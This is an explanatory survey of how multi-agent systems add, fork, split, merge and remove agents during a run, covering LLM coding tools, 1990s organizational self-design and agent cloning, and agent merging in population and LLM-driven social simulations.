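# Creating, merging and removing agents during a run in multi-agent language model systems

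## What it means to change the set of agents during a run

A language model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads some text, picks an action such as editing a file or searching the web, reads the outcome, and repeats this until it has finished the task. A multi-agent system has several such agents working together. A run is one continuous execution of the system on a task, a simulation or a stream of requests. Many systems keep the same team for the whole run, for instance a planner, a coder and a reviewer. Others change which agents are on the team during the run. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dynamic agents" for systems that create, modify or dismiss agents at runtime.

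The set of agents can change in five ways during a run. Spawning creates an agent from a fresh brief. Forking creates another agent that starts with all or part of an existing agent's context and memory. Splitting replaces an agent with several that divide its work, tools or memory, and merging replaces several agents with one. Pruning removes an agent from the run. Authors use these terms loosely, especially "fork" and "merge", so two systems described with the same word may do quite different things.

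### Why designers want the operations

Much of the pressure to add agents during a run comes from context, the text a model can see when it produces its next output. Context is limited in size, and problems can start before it is full. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an explanation of multi-agent work in the company's coding tool Codex, uses the term "context pollution" when useful information gets buried under test logs and exploration notes. The usual remedy is a subagent, an agent that another agent creates to do part of its work. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the July 2026 manual page for the coding tool Claude Code, advises using one when a side task would fill the main conversation with material that nobody will need again. The subagent reads the logs and returns a summary.

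Another reason to use several agents is that they can work in parallel. OpenAI's setup page *Subagents* gives the example of a code review that covers six topics, from security to unreliable tests, with one agent for each. Separate agents can also avoid mixing roles. According to Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, an agent that needs many different competencies runs into conflicts over how to write its prompt, how to divide its context and which objectives to pursue.

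Creating agents can raise or lower the cost of a run. Every subagent makes its own model and tool calls, so OpenAI warns that such runs consume more tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage) than comparable runs with one agent. But an orchestrator, the agent or program that creates other agents and collects their results, can send simple jobs to a cheaper model. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) express this trade-off as maximising the expected value of R − λC, where R scores the quality of the result, C is the cost of execution and λ is the weight on cost. A new agent raises C at once, so it is worth adding only if it raises R by more than λ times the extra cost. That is far from certain, because larger teams often amplify errors and coordination overhead, as Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Loosely-Structured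 Software*, a proposal for engineering such systems.

### The parts of an agent

Yue and colleagues divide an agent into instruction, context, tools and model, while Zhang and colleagues divide it into profile, memory, planning and action. Tracking what happens to an agent when agents are created, merged or removed is easier if we distinguish seven parts: model, instructions, context, memory, tools, permissions and identity.

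An agent's context is what the model works from at the present step, while its memory is the store it retrieves from. In the formal account of Qi and colleagues, an agent at step t receives an observation x_t and retrieves what is relevant from its memory m_t, which gives the context c_t = φ(x_t, m_t). It then reasons, plans and acts, and writes the episode h_t back into memory, which gives m_{t+1} = ψ(m_t, h_t). A copy that receives only the memory therefore lacks the conversation that the stored notes came from.

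Tools are the actions an agent can call, and permissions limit how it may use them. Two agents can have the same file editor while only one may change files outside a test folder. An agent's identity is the name or number the rest of the system uses to address it. Codex uses a path such as /root/researcher/summarizer (described in the guide *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2*, 2026), so a subagent's name also records which agent created it.

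Suppose agent A is repairing the checkout page of an online shop. Its instruction is to find out why card payments fail, and it already has a long conversation history. Its tools are a code editor, a test runner, web search and email. Of its ten memory items, 1 to 6 concern the shop's code and 7 to 10 concern the payment company. It may edit only the payments folder and email only the payment company.

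### The five operations applied to one agent

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spawn | A: four tools, items 1–10, long conversation | A unchanged. New agent B: web search, no memory items, only its brief in context |
| Fork | A: four tools, items 1–10, long conversation | A unchanged. New agent A2: the same four tools, copies of items 1–10 and of the conversation |
| Split | A: four tools, items 1–10 | C: editor, test runner, items 1–6. D: web search, email, items 7–10. A is gone |
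| Merge | C: two tools, items 1–6. D: two tools, items 7–10 | E: four tools, items 1–10. C and D are gone |
| Prune | A: four tools, items 1–10. B: web search, its own findings | A unchanged. B is gone, with any findings it has not handed over |

A spawns B to check whether the payment company has changed its interface. B does not receive A's conversation, but a new agent rarely starts with an empty context. An ordinary subagent in Claude Code receives a task message written by the parent model, and usually the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. B has to rediscover or do without whatever A leaves out of the message. B's permissions can also be narrower than A's. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a read-only research subagent alongside an implementation subagent that can edit.

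A fork suits a different need, such as trying a second repair from the same starting point. A2 begins with everything A knows, under a new identity, and their memories then change separately. If A stores an eleventh item, A2 does not have it. A fork may also be partial and copy, say, only items 1 to 6. According to the blog post *codex source dive subagents*, the Codex command that creates an agent can pass on none, all or the last N turns of the parent's conversation, so one command covers both spawning and forking. AgentSpawn, a system that creates helpers in the middle of a task, has a method for choosing which memory items to copy. A full copy can be cheaper than a fresh subagent when the job needs the same background. In Claude Code, for example, a fork has the same opening text as its parent and can reuse the parent's cached computation.

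A is easy to split in principle because its memory falls into two groups. An item that both successors need, such as a deadline, must go to both, or one of them will miss it. The split also has the benefit of dividing permissions, so that D reads web pages by strangers but cannot edit the code, while C edits the code and reads no web pages. Autonomous Topology Mutation, a scheme for testing a split before it takes effect, includes permission checks. Zhang and colleagues would keep capabilities together when they rely on the same documents and memory, and separate them when they need incompatible views of the task.

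Merging C and D into E reverses the split only if nothing has happened in between. Suppose C has since stored two new items and D one. E then inherits thirteen items, and item 13 may contradict item 4. There is no obvious way to join two conversations into one, so the system has to summarise them or choose between them. It also needs a rule for combining permissions. The union of the two sets gives E more power than either C or D had, while the intersection is empty and would leave E unable to edit or to send email.

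Pruning B is harmful unless B has already reported. Zhang and colleagues propose "end criteria" for each agent, such as the required outputs existing or the budget running out. An optional last step saves a summary before the agent stops.

### Merging agents and merging their results

Most of what developers call merging doesn't change the set of agents. If agent A reads a report written by agent B, A's context grows by one message, but there are still two agents, and neither has taken over the other's memory, tools or permissions. Codex merges results like this when it waits for several subagents and returns one consolidated answer, and Claude Code does so when a subagent's summary arrives in the main conversation. So if combining five agents' answers improves the score, that isn't evidence that one agent could replace the five.

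Proposals for merging the agents themselves are much harder to find. The "inheritance generator" of Zhang and colleagues comes close, deriving a child from several existing agents by selecting and combining fragments of their histories. If the parents keep working, however, this is a fork with more than one parent. The same design also lets an agent fork several branches to test different ideas, but the parent takes back only short, checked findings, so this again merges results rather than agents.

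### Quine: a fork that is closer to a spawn

*Quine* (Ke, 2026), the hardest system to classify, takes its vocabulary from operating systems. Each agent is a process, a running program with its own memory and ID number. Agents create others with "fork", renew themselves with "exec" and stop with "exit".

The Linux manual page *fork(2)* defines fork as duplicating the calling process. Parent and child have the same memory content at the moment of the fork, but the child gets its own process ID. Forking agent A in this sense would produce A2. Quine's fork instead starts a fresh instance of the same program with a new mission and an independent context window, so the child resembles B. Ke is not entirely consistent about this. He writes in one sentence that children inherit "context history" from the parent, but in both his life cycle diagram and his later discussion of delegation, the child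 starts with a fresh context.

The child also receives a copy of the parent's environment variables, which are short named pieces of text that the operating system attaches to a process. Ke suggests using them for compressed summaries of earlier work. If A had put all ten memory items there, its child would start with all ten, and "partial fork" would be a fair description. Without such notes, the operation is a spawn, whatever the command is called.

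In one trial, an agent had only eight turns to find the anomalous file among 1,000. It created ten workers, some of which created another 25 between them, for a total of 36 sessions including the original agent's. Spawning works well when, as in this search, a child needs its own sector of the files and little of the parent's conversation. Ke presents the trial as showing that the approach is feasible and claims no performance advantage.

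Quine's exec lets an agent close to its context limit save notes and restart itself with an empty context, keeping its process number and, by default, its mission. There is still only one agent afterward, so exec is not one of the five operations. In a test on finding passages in long texts, agents that read the material piece by piece and restarted when necessary succeeded on all eight samples, while loading the whole text at once failed on five. The sample is small, but it shows that a full context does not always require a second agent.

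Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, use "fork" in a sense closer to the original. They freeze the parent's state and start several branches from it, each with a private view of the files. The system keeps the changes from the first branch to commit and invalidates the other branches. For agents, this amounts to forking and then pruning, without merging, because the losing branches' changes never reach the parent. The file system has been built and creates a branch in under 350 microseconds, but the operating system call that could also copy a process's memory is still a proposal. With the file system alone, two agents can have separate copies of the files without either having a copy of the other's conversation.

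### Changes that leave the set of agents alone

Topology covers which agents exist and which can send messages to which. If agents C and D start by communicating only through an orchestrator and then write to each other directly, the topology changes while the set of agents stays the same. Yue and colleagues use the word only for the communication pattern, so a paper on "topology optimisation" may or may not involve creating agents.

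Pausing an agent differs from removing it, because a paused agent can still resume. In Claude Code, a subagent that has finished can usually resume with its full history when it receives a new message. The tool deletes these histories after 30 days by default, and only after that is the agent permanently gone. The built-in agents for exploring and planning are exceptions because they can't be resumed once they finish.

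Designing a team before the run starts, even automatically, is also different from changing its membership during the run. Yue and colleagues distinguish structure that developers or algorithms fix offline, structure that a system generates for one request before execution, and structure that it revises during execution. Their survey counts a system as dynamic if it creates a new team for every request, but if that team then stays fixed, its membership doesn't change during the run.

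Researchers also use "merging" to mean averaging the weights (numerical parameters) of two or more trained models. This changes only an agent's model. If C and D both switched to the averaged model, they would still be two agents with separate instructions, memories and permissions.

### Four questions for any such system

For every system that changes its own set of agents, we can ask what triggers the change, what state and permissions carry over, and whether anyone can undo it.

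A trigger is the measurement or judgement that starts the change. Codex creates subagents only when the user explicitly asks. In Claude Code, the model can delegate without being asked, by matching the task to a written description of each subagent. Other systems rely on test results, estimates of difficulty or cost. Yue and colleagues find that reliable checks make bolder changes practical, because a system can reject bad arrangements with little effort.

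The spawned agent receives none of A's ten memory items, and the fork of A receives all ten. These are the two extremes of how much state a new agent can inherit. A new agent repeats work if it inherits too little, while inheriting too much clutters its context and passes on the parent's mistakes.

Permission inheritance determines which tools and access rights a new agent receives from its creator. In both Codex and Claude Code, subagents inherit a parent's setting to skip approval requests. If a user switches off approval requests during a Codex session, each new subagent starts with that setting, even if its own configuration file has a different default. A Claude Code subagent cannot return to asking for approval while its parent runs in the mode that skips these requests, although a developer can still withhold a tool from it. Creating agents is also a permission, and both tools limit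 it. Codex by default allows one level of subagents and six open threads, and Claude Code allows up to five levels.

Rollback means returning to an earlier arrangement or state after a change has failed. Removing an agent does not undo its actions. Wang and Zheng can discard every file a failed branch has altered, but an email that D has sent to the payment company cannot be recalled. Ke argues that agents need "rollback without amnesia", a way to reverse a failed attempt's file edits while keeping the lessons from it. He lists this among the features that operating system processes, and therefore Quine, do not yet provide.

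## Dividing and recombining agents before language models

Programs that changed their own number of agents during a run existed long before language models. Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, which studies how several programs solve problems together, called the approach organizational self-design. The agents decide how many of them there should be and which does what, and revise this as the workload changes. Kamboj (2009), in *The Use of Organizational Self-Design to Coordinate Multiagent Systems*, traces the idea to 1983 work by Corkill and Lesser, who did not fully develop it.

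### Splitting and merging sets of rules

The early systems that put the idea into practice were production systems, which are programs made of if-then rules and a working memory of facts. Such a program repeatedly picks a rule whose conditions match the facts and carries out that rule's action. By 1990, new techniques had made these programs several times faster. In *An Organizational Approach to Adaptive Production Systems*, Ishida, Yokoo and Gasser (1990) argued that speed alone was not enough where demands kept changing, and they replaced the single program with an organization of several production systems, each one an agent.

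*An Organizational Approach to Real-Time Continuous Problem Solving* (Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo, 1992) describes several organizations of agents that share one pool of processors. Requests arrive continuously at varying rates, and each needs a useful result within a time limit that may change. An overloaded agent decomposes so that more of the work can run in parallel. When the load lightens, agents compose with each other, which frees processors that other organizations need. The purpose is to equalize response times. Decomposition is a split in the sense used so far, and composition is a merge of the agents themselves.

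Suppose an agent in an online shop has three rules. R1 marks an order as payable once the card check succeeds, R2 reserves stock for a payable order, and R3 prints a label for an order with reserved stock. When orders arrive too fast, the agent decomposes into P, which takes R1, and Q, which takes R2 and R3. P must then message Q each time it marks an order as payable. This dependency is explicit in the rules, because "payable" appears in the action of R1 and the condition of R2. If a rule in P and a rule in Q could change the same fact, the two agents would also have to coordinate before either changed it. When orders slow down, P and Q compose into one agent that has all three rules and both sets of facts, and no longer needs the messages.

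Ishida, Gasser and Yokoo (1992), in *Organization self-design of distributed production systems*, formalize what the agents need to know for this as "organizational knowledge", meaning the potential and necessary interactions among them. Merging agents (composition) or splitting them (decomposition) therefore changes both the number of agents and how knowledge is distributed between them. The researchers simulated the load-balancing problem and took the results as proof that the two operations work for adaptive real-time systems. The simulations support a claim about time limits and shared processors, but they are little evidence of whether splitting an agent improves its answers, since the rules are the same before and after.

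### Passing on tasks, moving or cloning

Cloning copies a whole agent and divides its queue of tasks, whereas decomposition divides the agent's rules. Decker and Sycara (1996), in *Cloning for Intelligent Adaptive Information Agents*, used cloning in a system for managing financial portfolios. The designers could not accurately predict future workloads, changes to existing information requests, or which agents and data sources would fail or join. Decker and Sycara treated cloning as a way to adapt how agents execute tasks, alongside ways to adapt their plans, schedules and organization.

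The usual remedies for an overloaded agent were to pass tasks to other agents or to move the agent to another machine. Shehory, Sycara and colleagues (1998), in *Agent Cloning*, argue that cloning can do both. A clone on another machine can take over some of the original's tasks, even if no existing agent has the skills for them. If the original then stops, the agent has in effect moved there.

The right option depends on where there is spare capacity. If a suitable agent is idle, handing it a few tasks avoids the work of creating another. If the agent's own machine is crowded and another has room, moving the agent there helps. If every suitable agent is busy and a machine is free, cloning the agent adds capacity, which the other two options cannot do.

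According to Kamboj, an agent in this scheme clones itself if it detects that it is overloaded and that the system has unused resources. The second condition matters because a clone that competes for the same busy processor adds overhead but no capacity. The clone is a perfect replica with the same roles and responsibilities, and it receives part of the original's load. The agents can also merge or die. A companion paper, *Increasing Resource Utilization and Task Performance by Agent Cloning* (Shehory, Sycara and colleagues, 1998), again supports cloning with simulations.

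### Calculating overload from deadlines

Kamboj's dissertation, supervised by Keith Decker, builds on both lines of work and sets out the whole calculation behind a decision to add an agent. Each agent compares the time its tasks need with the time it can give them. Kamboj uses this comparison rather than missed deadlines because the time a task takes varies randomly. A single miss may be due to chance, and by the time an agent has missed several deadlines, those tasks have already failed.

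The agents describe their work in TÆMS, a notation that breaks a task into subtasks and finally into executable methods. Each method has several possible outcomes, with probabilities and durations. For example, a method might last 3 to 5 clock cycles with one outcome and 5 to 7 with another. Its minimum time is 3, the least in which it can finish, and its guaranteed time is 7, by which it always finishes unless something breaks. If a task needs all its subtasks, its minimum and guaranteed times are the sums of theirs; if it needs only one, it takes the smallest of each.

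To find the time available, the agent divides the timeline at every arrival and deadline, then splits each interval equally among the tasks outstanding in it. The table shows the resulting shares for the four tasks in Kamboj's example.

| Task | Arrival | Deadline | Shares of the slices | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 + ½ + ½ | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | ½ + ½ + ½ | 1½ |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | ½ | ½ |
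| 4 | 3 | 8 | ½ + ½ + 2 | 3 |

Task 1 gets all of the first cycle, half of the next, which it shares with task 2, and a quarter of each of the two cycles in which all four tasks are waiting, for a total of 2 cycles. If it consisted of the method above, it would need at least 3. The agent would be bound to fail, so it would spawn another agent immediately. If the time available is above the guaranteed time for every task, the agent does nothing. Equal sharing is a simplification, and Kamboj points out that an agent could sometimes do better by dropping a task.

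Between the minimum and the guaranteed time, failure is possible but not certain, and the agent decides by chance. The probability of keeping the present organization is p = e^(−ΔE/kT), where T is the time since the last reorganization, k is a constant and ΔE stands for the amount of overload. For spawning,

ΔE = 1 / [α(available − minimum) + (1 − α)(guaranteed − minimum)],

with α a weight between the two terms. ΔE is large, and a change likely, when the time available is barely above the minimum. The formula comes from simulated annealing, a search method that makes large changes freely at first and fewer as it settles.

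With 5 cycles available and α = 0.5, the same method gives ΔE = 1/3. If k is 0.1, the probability of a change is about 96% one cycle after the last reorganization, 28% after ten cycles and 3% after a hundred, so a settled organization does not respond to most brief surges. Kamboj also caps p so that even an old organization has some chance of responding.

### Choosing what to hand over

Once an agent has decided to spawn, it can either clone itself and give away half the outstanding tasks, or break up its task structure and give away some of the subtasks. Kamboj uses "spawn" for both, which is broader than starting a new agent from a brief. Breaking up the task is the only option when it is too big for any single agent, and it usually takes fewer resources because each agent needs only enough for its own part. Cloning works better when the subtasks depend heavily on one another, because dividing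 them would force the two agents to coordinate constantly.

Preliminary experiments led Kamboj to a hybrid policy. The agent starts with a constant ψ and multiplies it by four factors of the form 1 − ξv, where v measures one feature of the proposed break-up and ξ is its weight. The four features are

- how unequal the two parts would be in execution time,
- what share of the dependencies between subtasks the break-up would cut,
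- how the resource cost compares with that of cloning,
- how much time each task has, relative to the time it is expected to need.

The agent breaks up its tasks if the product is above a fixed threshold and clones itself otherwise. Cutting two of four dependencies, with a weight of 0.5, would reduce a break-up's score by a quarter.

Designers can also restrict the agents' choices through norms. One norm forbids breaking up a particular task, and others require either the same agent or different agents to perform two given tasks. For example, a norm could require one agent to approve a payment and a different agent to make it. This is the closest the design comes to limiting permissions, though it governs the assignment of work rather than access rights.

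Whether dividing agents is useful depends on how similar the later problems are. Kamboj contrasts self-design with the contract net protocol, an older method in which agents bid for each task as it arrives. Bidding is efficient when no two problems are alike, but a lasting division of roles reduces coordination when problems share a structure, because the agents do not have to negotiate each time.

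### Recombining without oscillation

An idle agent may still use processor time while it waits, or hold network bandwidth that others could use. Kamboj's agents therefore consider composition after they have been idle for a given number of cycles. They use the same probability formula with ΔE = β × idle time, where β is a constant, so a merge becomes more likely the longer an agent is idle. Busy agents can also benefit from merging if they lose more time communicating than they gain from working in parallel.

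A worked example in the dissertation begins with one agent, which spawns two more at time 5. Agent 2 spawns agent 3 at time 68, the original agent spawns agent 4 at time 72, and agents 3 and 4 compose, or merge, at time 122. Because agents 3 and 4 had different parents, their composition creates an organization that had not existed before, rather than just undoing an earlier division.

The danger is that the agents divide and recombine over and over. Suppose an agent splits when its load exceeds 90% of capacity, and two agents merge when each is below 50%. An agent at 92% splits into two at 46% each. Both are under 50%, so they merge, and the merged agent is back at 92%. This cycle can continue indefinitely even though the incoming work has not changed.

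A gap between the thresholds for splitting and merging prevents agents from repeatedly doing both. If agents merge only when their combined load falls below 60%, two agents at 46% each stay separate. If their combined load later drops to 55%, they merge, and the merged agent does not split until its load rises above 90%. Engineers call this hysteresis. However, between 60% and 90% the number of agents depends on what happened earlier, so the system may occupy two processors when one would be enough. The gap must be wider than ordinary fluctuations in load and wide enough to absorb any extra work that coordination creates.

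Kamboj sets no fixed pair of thresholds, but spawning and composition are somewhat separated because a forecast of missed deadlines triggers the first and a record of past idleness triggers the second. The agents react "fast to bad news", as Kamboj puts it, and slowly to good news. The annealing formula gives only limited protection against oscillation. It makes change unlikely in an organization that has been stable for a long time, but most likely just after a reorganization, when a hasty reversal would do the most harm. Kamboj wants this because the agents are then still adjusting to new conditions. The waiting period before an idle agent considers merging prevents an immediate merge.

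Even that can fail if work comes in bursts, because agents that merge in each quiet spell will have to divide again at the next burst, however far apart the load thresholds are. Either the waiting period would have to be longer than the usual pause between bursts, or the system would have to accept the overhead of reorganizing each time. Kamboj's measure of success includes this overhead. It adds up the utility of the completed tasks and subtracts a penalty for every organization the agents form, covering the creation of agents, their resources and their coordination, so a division followed by a recombination incurs the penalty twice.

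Merging also reduces protection against failures. If three agents each hold a different way of completing a task, all three must fail before the task becomes impossible. If two of them merge, two failures are enough. Kamboj observes the same tension with deadlines. Relaxing them gives agents more time to recover from failures but also leads the system to use fewer agents, which makes it more fragile.

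### Why these agents were easy to merge

The state of these agents consists of separate pieces with known uses. Each rule specifies the facts it depends on, so after a split each fact goes to whichever agent has a rule that mentions it, and after a merge the new agent takes all the rules and facts. Restarting one of Kamboj's agents after a failure likewise requires specific information: its part of the task structure, its outstanding tasks, a record of the methods it has already executed, and its commitments to other agents. Each agent includes this information in its replies when others check that it is still running, so they can rebuild the agent from its last reply.

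A language model agent has no such list. Its state is mostly text, and a note about a customer's failed payment doesn't specify which later decisions will depend on it. Usually another model has to judge which successor needs the note, and it can be wrong. Merging is also harder, because the notes of two language model agents may conflict, whereas the rules of two production systems keep their meaning when combined, although they may take longer to match. Overload is harder to measure too, and the Autonomous Topology Mutation scheme cannot simply compare clock cycles with deadlines.

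Even with exact state, finding the best division was hard. An agent with n roles has about 2^n ways of choosing which ones to give away, far too many to check when n is large. Kamboj suggests considering only one role at a time. Every organization is still possible, because agents that have each taken one role can later compose into an agent with both. This shortcut relies on merging being exact, so that a poor division wastes some time and resources but loses no knowledge. If every merge meant summarizing two conversations, correcting a bad split would lose information, and agents would need to split more carefully.

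## Merging and splitting simulated people to keep a simulation accurate and affordable

The agents of Ishida and Kamboj carried out tasks, so merging two of them left the tasks unchanged. In a population simulation, each agent represents a person, an animal or a cell. The researcher is studying the agents' behavior, so merging two of them can change the result as well as the amount of computation.

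### Deaths and merges

A population simulation can lose an agent when a simulated person dies, or when the modeller merges two similar people into one agent that counts as two because the full population would take too long to compute. A merge reduces the number of agents but, unlike a death, leaves the number of simulated people unchanged. Likewise, a split adds an agent but, unlike a birth, does not add a person.

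Large simulations don't always need merging. Breitwieser's (2025) doctoral thesis on very large agent-based simulations presents BioDynaMo, a software platform that includes reproduction and mortality as standard model features. An extended version can simulate 500 billion agents without merging them, by spreading the work over many servers and sending less data between them. That works when each agent follows a few rules that need little computation, but merging becomes attractive when the computers are slower or each agent's decision takes more computation.

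### One agent that counts for many

Ecologists ran into this problem early, with models of fish and insects, and usually responded by simulating fewer individuals. Scheffer, DeAngelis and colleagues (1995) write in *Super-individuals* that this can lose variation, make the population fluctuate irregularly and make the results depend heavily on the random numbers drawn. They proposed giving each agent one more variable, a weight equal to the number of real individuals it represents. An agent with a weight of 1 is an ordinary individual, and one with a weight of 1,000 is a super-individual. The rest of the model stays the same, so a researcher can rerun it with smaller weights to check whether a pattern came only from grouping individuals together.

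A modeller can split a super-individual by replacing, for example, an agent of weight 1,000 with two identical agents of weight 500, which may then move apart. Splitting can also be triggered automatically. The method in *Spatially explicit individual-based modeling using a fixed super-individual density* resamples the agents in one part of the map when their number leaves a set range or their weights become too uneven.

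Death is harder to handle. Suppose one agent represents 1,000 aphids, each with a 10% chance of dying today. *A comparative analysis of parallel processing and super-individual methods* (Parry and Evans, 2008) describes three options. The modeller can reduce the agent's weight to about 900, do the same but merge agents once their weight falls below half its starting value, or give the whole agent a 10% chance of dying. The last option takes the least computation and still leaves 900 aphids alive on average, although in any one run either all 1,000 survive or none do.

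Parry and Evans chose that option and measured the error it caused. Their model released aphids from the centre of a grid of 50 by 50 cells and followed them for 120 simulated days, with 30 runs for each setting. Only one of the combinations they tried, 10,000 aphids in 1,000 agents of weight 10, stayed within the full model's 95% confidence limits throughout. Even that combination produced a spatial error that a count of the whole population would not have shown. The aphids clustered in fewer cells near the centre because the ten aphids in each agent had to move together.

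With 500,000 aphids, the model ran more than 500 times faster at a weight of 100,000 and roughly 100 to 300 times faster at the safer weights of 10 to 100. Parry and Evans nevertheless advised against the method for spatial models in which crowding affects behaviour, unless the modeller takes better account of individual variation. Spreading the original agents over several processors reproduced the full model's results, but it took more than five processors to make the model significantly faster.

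### What an average erases

Merging can also cause errors when agents don't move and nothing is random. Suppose a simulated town has 100 agents, fifty with savings of 0 and fifty with savings of 10. Each agent buys a product if its savings exceed 4, so fifty buy. If the modeller merges all 100 into one agent with the mean savings of 5 and a weight of 100, the merged agent buys, and the simulation records 100 purchases instead of 50.

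The merge preserves the number of people and their total savings of 500, but it doubles the purchases because the buying rule has a threshold. If everyone instead spent a tenth of their savings, the merged agent would give the right total of 50. Averaging is safe when a rule is proportional to the averaged quantity, but most rules about human decisions are not proportional in this way.

The error also carries over into later rounds. Suppose the product costs 4 and is on sale twice.

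| | Buyers in round 1 | Savings afterwards | Buyers in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 50 | 50 people have 0, 50 have 6 | 50 |
| One merged agent of weight 100 | 100 | 100 people have 1 | 0 |

Both versions end with 100 purchases, so a researcher who checks only the final total would miss that the merged version is wrong in both rounds.

Splitting the merged agent before the first sale would not help, because two agents of weight 50 would each inherit savings of 5 and both would buy. The mean would also be 5 if 99 people had 4 and one had 104, but then only one person would buy. A mean of 5 is compatible with any number of buyers from 1 to 100. Storing the standard deviation as well would narrow the possibilities but still not determine the number of buyers. If 80 people had 2.5 and 20 had 15, the mean and standard deviation would both be 5, as in the original town, yet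 only 20 people would buy. The modeller can recover the original two groups of 50 only if they kept a record of them.

A better merge would have produced two agents of weight 50, one with savings of 0 and one with savings of 10. That would have cut the number of agents from 100 to 2 and given the correct answer in both rounds.

### Compressing only identical agents

*Dynamic Agent Compression* (Wendel and Dibble, 2007) automates this kind of merge. A program called the compression manager puts identical agents into a container, which stores one copy of their attributes and a count. The rest of the model still addresses the agents as if they were separate. When one of them changes, the manager makes it an individual again, and if it later matches another group, the manager puts it into that group's container. In the town, the manager would start with two containers of 50. If one person with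 no savings earned 3, that container's count would fall to 49 and the person would become a separate agent.

The modeller also marks which attributes matter. In Wendel and Dibble's example of agents looking for food, hungry agents move constantly and should never be compressed, while well-fed agents at the same location can share a container. Names make no difference to behaviour, so the container keeps a list of them and gives a departing agent one at random. This is harmless as long as the agents are interchangeable.

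Because this version merges only identical agents, it loses no information. In a test with one million agents, of which at most 5% were uncompressed at any moment, it ran about ten times faster than the ordinary model. With 100 to 500 agents it was slightly slower, because managing the containers took more time than compression saved. Compression speeds up only the part of the run spent on agents, which limits the possible gain. If that part takes 94% of the time, reducing it to nothing would make the run only 17 times faster.

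Wendel and Dibble also discuss a lossy version that would merge agents that are merely similar, but they didn't test it. They warn that clustering may discard details that matter, and they recommend varying the degree of compression to see whether the results change.

### Sharing one model call among many people

Language model agents are poor candidates for lossless compression because two simulated people with different biographies and memories are almost never identical, although they may well give the same answer to a question. Simulating them also takes a lot of computation. If every agent calls the model in every round, N agents and T rounds require N × T calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between computing power, run time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one.

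One response is to represent a whole group of people with a single agent. *GA-S³* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this to predict how much traffic 30 online news events would attract over a week. A language model divides a country's population into groups, then divides those groups again. With one layer of groups, the average error was 69%, about the same as for two earlier systems. Two layers reduced it to 34% and three to 16%. Because the predictions were compared with real traffic, this is good evidence that coarse groups erase differences that matter. But the division depends on the event's country and subject, so the groups form before the simulated week begins and don't split in response to what happens during it.

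Most other systems keep a separate record for each person and group people only to work out their decisions. *Large Population Models* (2025) sorts people into archetypes by the factors that influence a decision. The system asks the model several times how each archetype would respond to each option, turns the answers into probabilities and draws a decision for every individual. With 20 archetypes and three options, asking each question ten times takes 600 calls, even for a million people. The number of archetypes can change during a run, and people can move between them. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) uses the same idea and acknowledges that archetypes may miss some differences between individuals.

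*PhysicsAgentABM* (Venkatesh, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to merging and splitting in the older sense, but applies it to groups of people. The method merges clusters whose members behave alike, splits clusters with mixed behaviour, and revises the clusters again if measures of their quality get worse. It then estimates how likely the members of each cluster are to, for example, catch a disease or recover. Each person's chance also depends on their own attributes and contacts, but calculating this requires no further model calls. The paper reports up to six to eight times fewer calls.

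*Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes TopoSim, a system that forms new groups of simulated social media users in every round. It compares users by their position in the network, their current opinion, their resistance to changing it, and the opinions they have just been exposed to. Users can share a language model call only if they are close enough on all four. TopoSim calls the model for the most typical member of each group and gives the resulting opinion to the others.

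Grouping agents this way saved 43% of tokens with 50 agents, 77% with 500, and up to 93% in a simulation of 196 users with long profiles. Overall trends stayed close to those of a simulation that called the model for everyone, but only 32% of individuals in the 50-agent simulation and 54% in the 500-agent simulation went through exactly the same sequence of opinions. Random grouping into the same number of groups produced more than twice the average error.

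Xu and colleagues also compared their system with a real discussion on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. Sharing calls saved tokens, but the simulated opinions later drifted away from the real ones. The drift shrank when the prompts emphasised the neighbours who most influenced each user. A baseline that treated all neighbours equally also drifted, so agreement with a complete simulation would not have shown that the result was realistic.

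### Checking the shared answers

*APS* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on simulated people whose answers are estimated without calling the model. In each round, it calls the model for a sample of prototypes and separately for each of the most unusual people, whom no prototype represents well. It estimates everyone else's answers from the most similar prototypes, then audits some of those estimates by asking the model what those people would have done.

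Suppose the prototypes imply that all 100 people in the town will buy. The system audits ten people, each of whom had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and finds that five won't buy. Each audited person stands for ten, so the system lowers its estimate by 50 and reports 50 buyers. In general, it divides each error by that person's chance of selection and adds up the results. This corrects an average without knowing in advance which differences matter. However, it corrects only the reported total. The audited answers don't replace the agents' stored decisions, so the next round's prompts still describe all 100 people as buyers.

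Zheng and colleagues tested the system by simulating eight rounds of public opinion after an imaginary chemical attack on a subway. The simulated people had profiles based on an international survey and chose from five possible answers. The researchers measured the error in the final distribution of answers with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

| People | Model calls | Reduction in calls | Divergence from the full simulation | Individuals with the same final answer |
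|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,800 | 3.8 times | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 172,000 | 4.7 times | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1 million | 83,400 | 96 times | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10 million | 209,900 | 381 times | 0.094 | 54% |

The two largest runs used a different model and a sparser schedule of calls, so the growth in error is not due to population size alone. The run with ten million people took about 27 hours instead of nine and a half days. In a separate test where both versions made the same number of calls, the audits reduced the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019. The system is therefore useful for estimating how many people give each answer, but a researcher can't rely on any one person's history as a faithful simulation of that person.

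Another option is to train a second model that imitates the first but needs less compute. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) relies partly on this method to reach its population of one billion. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the method to their own task, its divergence at ten million people was 0.264, compared with 0.094 for their own method.

Instead of sharing, researchers can call the model less often. *WhatIf* (2026) simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony and calls a small model only for those whose situation has changed. The model decides where a person wants to go and why, and ordinary software moves them there. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that such hybrids often restrict what the language model may decide.

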